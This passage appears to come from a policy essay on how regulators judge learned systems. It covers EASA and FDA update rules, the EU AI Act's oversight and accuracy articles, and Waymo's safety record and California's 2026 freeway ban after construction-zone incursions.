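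EASA will initially accept learned components only below Levels A and B, and only if they learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. The joint standard from EUROCAE and SAE, ED-324/ARP6983, has the same limit. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that its working group couldn't agree on guidance for Levels A and B.

They expected the standard in mid-2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026, and the supporting documents aren't due until June 2027. EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation. In June EASA also extended its draft guidance to reinforcement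 learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and to more autonomous systems. Until the rules are final, the agency handles early applications by writing special conditions case by case.

### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration reviews evidence of how well a diagnostic model performs on data from the kind of patients it is meant for. Most makers only have to show that their device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market, which often doesn't take a clinical trial. A maker normally has to apply again if it changes its device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Updates are therefore a problem for medical regulators too, because this rule works less well for a network that could be retrained every month than for a pacemaker.

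In December 2022 Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes changes to a device before the maker carries them out. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. A plan lists the specific changes and gives a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each new version, including the results it must achieve. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will control the risks. A maker that follows the approved plan can release the update without a new application. The approval doesn't cover changes outside the plan or versions that fail their tests.

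Suppose a model that flags strokes on brain scans found 950 of 1,000 strokes in its original test. The plan lets the maker retrain it for a new type of scanner. If the plan only required each version to come within one percentage point of the previous one, ten updates could lower detection from 95% to 85% without breaking the rule. Comparing every update with the original version prevents this decline.

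The number of attempts matters too. Suppose each retrained model is just at the limit and so has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If the maker trains ten such models and tests each on fresh cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A good plan therefore also limits how many times the maker can try, or requires stronger evidence from a model that passed after several others had failed.

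A plan like this deals well with part of the problem of updates, because the regulator can judge the method of producing new versions without understanding any version's decision rule. But a limit on total errors doesn't protect doctors from unfamiliar ones, so the plan could also set a minimum compatibility score.

After approval, makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and the agency can order a recall. These reports work better for a broken pump than for a diagnostic model. If the model misses a small stroke and the patient gets worse, the doctor may blame the illness and never report the model.

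### Oversight and accuracy in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to many industries. It calls some systems "high-risk", including software that sorts job applicants or scores people for credit, and many medical devices. Article 14 covers human supervision of these systems, and Article 15 covers how well they must work.

Under Article 14, developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As appropriate to the system, supervisors must be able to:

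- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

A supervisor can meet these requirements without knowing the decision rule. For example, a bank employee could meet the first by knowing that a credit model is unreliable for people who have recently moved to the country, even if nobody knows why. This is close to the weaker reading of the tracing condition, in which a responsible person has to know how the system typically behaves.

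The duty to keep supervisors aware of automation bias is probably not enough, given how often people in experiments followed bad advice. A developer could provide a warning, a training course and a stop button without measuring whether supervisors catch errors. The word "effectively" gives an authority some reason to ask for that measurement. One simple method is to plant known errors among real cases and count how many the supervisors correct. EASA (2026) seems to share the concern, since it told a conference of aviation authorities that simply placing a human in the loop is not enough.

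Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and how the developer measured it. The article doesn't set a maximum error rate or a confidence level. That is understandable in a law that covers both hiring and heart monitors, but it leaves the hardest decision, how much error to allow, to technical standards and the authorities that apply them. A developer could technically meet the disclosure duty by reporting one accuracy figure for everyone, although other articles require it to consider the groups the system will affect.

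The Act also requires developers to collect performance data after release and to report serious incidents, and it allows authorities to order a dangerous system off the market. It therefore requires some evidence of every kind, but sets few numerical requirements for any of it.

The duties for high-risk systems aren't yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from a year later to AI in products such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

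The Act applies these articles to aircraft only indirectly, by amending aviation law so that future aviation rules take account of them. EASA wrote its November 2025 proposal in response to the part of the Act that contains Articles 14 and 15.

### Waymo's record on city streets

Driverless cars have a much larger record of outcomes than most learned systems. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, they were in 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, and 82% fewer that caused any injury.

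The published differences imply that Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, whereas human drivers would have been in about 58. The gap is too wide to be luck, because the 95% interval for an observed count of 3 runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 would be 85% below the human figure. For crashes with any injury, the counts are about 183 for Waymo and 1,024 for human drivers. All of these counts include crashes that were someone else's fault.

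People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human benchmark to allow for them. Without that correction, its cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, since some districts are more dangerous than others. The reduction varies by type of crash, with 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle ran into the back of another.

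A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, reached a similar result by a different method. Its researchers removed duplicates from the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024, then judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). They had 68% fewer of all the crashes that people would report, but the reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

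The study isn't fully independent of Waymo, because the company supplied the mileage. Federal rules require operators of driverless cars to report crashes but not miles, and no other company volunteered its mileage, so IIHS couldn't calculate a crash rate for any of Waymo's competitors. The institute concluded that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion, which is a serious problem for a regulator that wants to judge by outcomes.

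Kalra and Paddock calculated that 275 million miles without a death would show that driverless cars are at least as safe as human drivers. Waymo's total is 271.3 million miles, but it doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes because it says it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. Its category of serious injuries includes deaths, so the number of deaths can't be much more than three. If there were none, Waymo's mileage would give almost exactly 95% confidence. A test that allowed for one death would require about 435 million miles. If all three serious-injury crashes were fatal, Waymo's rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, the same as the national death rate in 2013.

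That last comparison makes Waymo look worse than it should, because the national figure counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, while Waymo counts every fatal crash involving one of its cars. Still, the published data aren't enough to determine whether its cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers. The data also combine many versions of the software. Waymo reasonably explains that dividing the miles by version would leave too few for each. But under Littlewood's cautious rule, which restarts the count after every change, the current version would have a much shorter record.

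The human benchmarks cover only surface streets, not freeways, where Waymo says its mileage is still too limited for a comparison.

### Construction zones on the freeway

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. Co-CEO Tekedra Mawakana said that on freeways "the edge cases are different", and an engineering director mentioned construction and police activity among the differences (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

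The first reported problems came in Phoenix, where a Waymo car drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned construction zone on 11 April 2026. Five similar incidents followed eight days later. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, the software had either failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

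One passenger that month, Elliot Slade, told CBS that the car sped up when it should have stopped, and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die. Waymo stopped freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles, which in practice meant updating their software. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car down when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and made remote staff better able to help a car that had entered one. It started updating the cars on 16 June, began to return to freeways on 25 June and finished the updates on 29 June.

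On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the construction zone encounters. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company then suspended freeway rides in every city where it offered them.

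The DMV stressed that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for those in May. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists other failures in unusual conditions. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 after some passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights, and it paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were driving into flooded streets.

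### What California asks for

California approved a new version of its rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026 (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). A company that wants to put driverless cars into service must submit a safety case, an organised argument that the system is safe, with evidence for each part. It must also have tested the cars for at least 50,000 miles in the conditions where they will operate. To add a new type of road, such as freeways, it needs an amended permit, an updated safety case and at least 25,000 test miles.

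These distances are too short to reveal much about crash rates. Human drivers in Waymo's benchmark have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A car with the same rate would complete 50,000 miles without an injury crash about 83% of the time, and 25,000 miles about 91% of the time. A car with three times that rate would still complete 25,000 miles without one about 75% of the time. The mileage requirement can expose gross faults, but most of the evidence that a car is safe has to come from the safety case.

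The rules also cover what happens when the evidence turns out to be wrong. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the department can immediately limit a permit by area, type of road, weather or time of day if it finds an imminent hazard. It can do this without anyone understanding why the software behaved as it did. The company can get the limit lifted by submitting data that show how it has corrected the fault.

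### Two readings of the ban

Critics of the ban can argue that California ignored the best safety record any driverless car has had. Nobody was hurt in November, and Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, according to the analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. People who can't take a driverless taxi on the freeway will mostly ride with a human driver instead. If Waymo's cars are as much safer than human drivers on freeways as they are in cities, the ban will cause injuries that nobody will connect with it. The DMV's public explanation also cites only the incidents, and doesn't compare them with how often human drivers enter closed lanes, which they do too.

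This is a fair argument about costs, but its key assumption has little evidence behind it. A record from city streets belongs to a different reference class from freeway driving, and an overall crash rate could hide the problem even if it included freeways. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 passes an active construction zone, and that a fleet's injury rate there is 100 times its usual rate. The overall rate would be only about 1% higher than if those zones were no more dangerous than other roads. Waymo's figure would rise from 0.67 injury crashes per million miles to about 0.68, and nobody would notice the change even though workers in those zones would be in considerable danger.

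The cars also share their software, so several can make the same mistake. On 18 May seven Waymo cars entered lanes under construction, whereas a driver who misreads a row of cones usually puts only one car in the wrong lane. The absence of injuries is weak evidence because there were only 16 incursions. If one incursion in 20 injured somebody, there would still be about a 44% chance of no injuries in 16, even if they were independent.

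On the other reading, which fits the evidence better, the regulator asked Waymo to show that its cars could handle the one condition in which they had failed. The restriction was narrow, and Waymo continued to provide more than half a million rides a week on surface streets, where the record applies. The DMV had also seen Waymo identify a cause, change the software and return to the freeways, but its cars entered another construction zone 19 weeks later. The DMV would reasonably give less weight to a second assurance that the company had fixed the fault.

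Neither Waymo nor the DMV has given the figure needed to judge whether the fault is fixed. Waymo's recall report lists the cars that entered construction zones but not how many zones its cars handled correctly, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. The rules require the DMV to lift a restriction once it is satisfied that the company has dealt with the fault, but they don't specify an acceptable failure rate. If the department set the limit at one incursion per 1,000 closures, Waymo's cars would have to handle about 3,000 closures without a failure to show with 95% confidence that they met the limit. Seven cars passing the same cones on one night would provide little more evidence than one car.

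Waymo says it is continuing freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect some of this evidence during the ban. But when a specialist takes over near a closure, engineers have to work out whether the car would have driven into the closed area. They could replay the recorded approach in a simulator, and count the takeover as a failure if they still can't tell.
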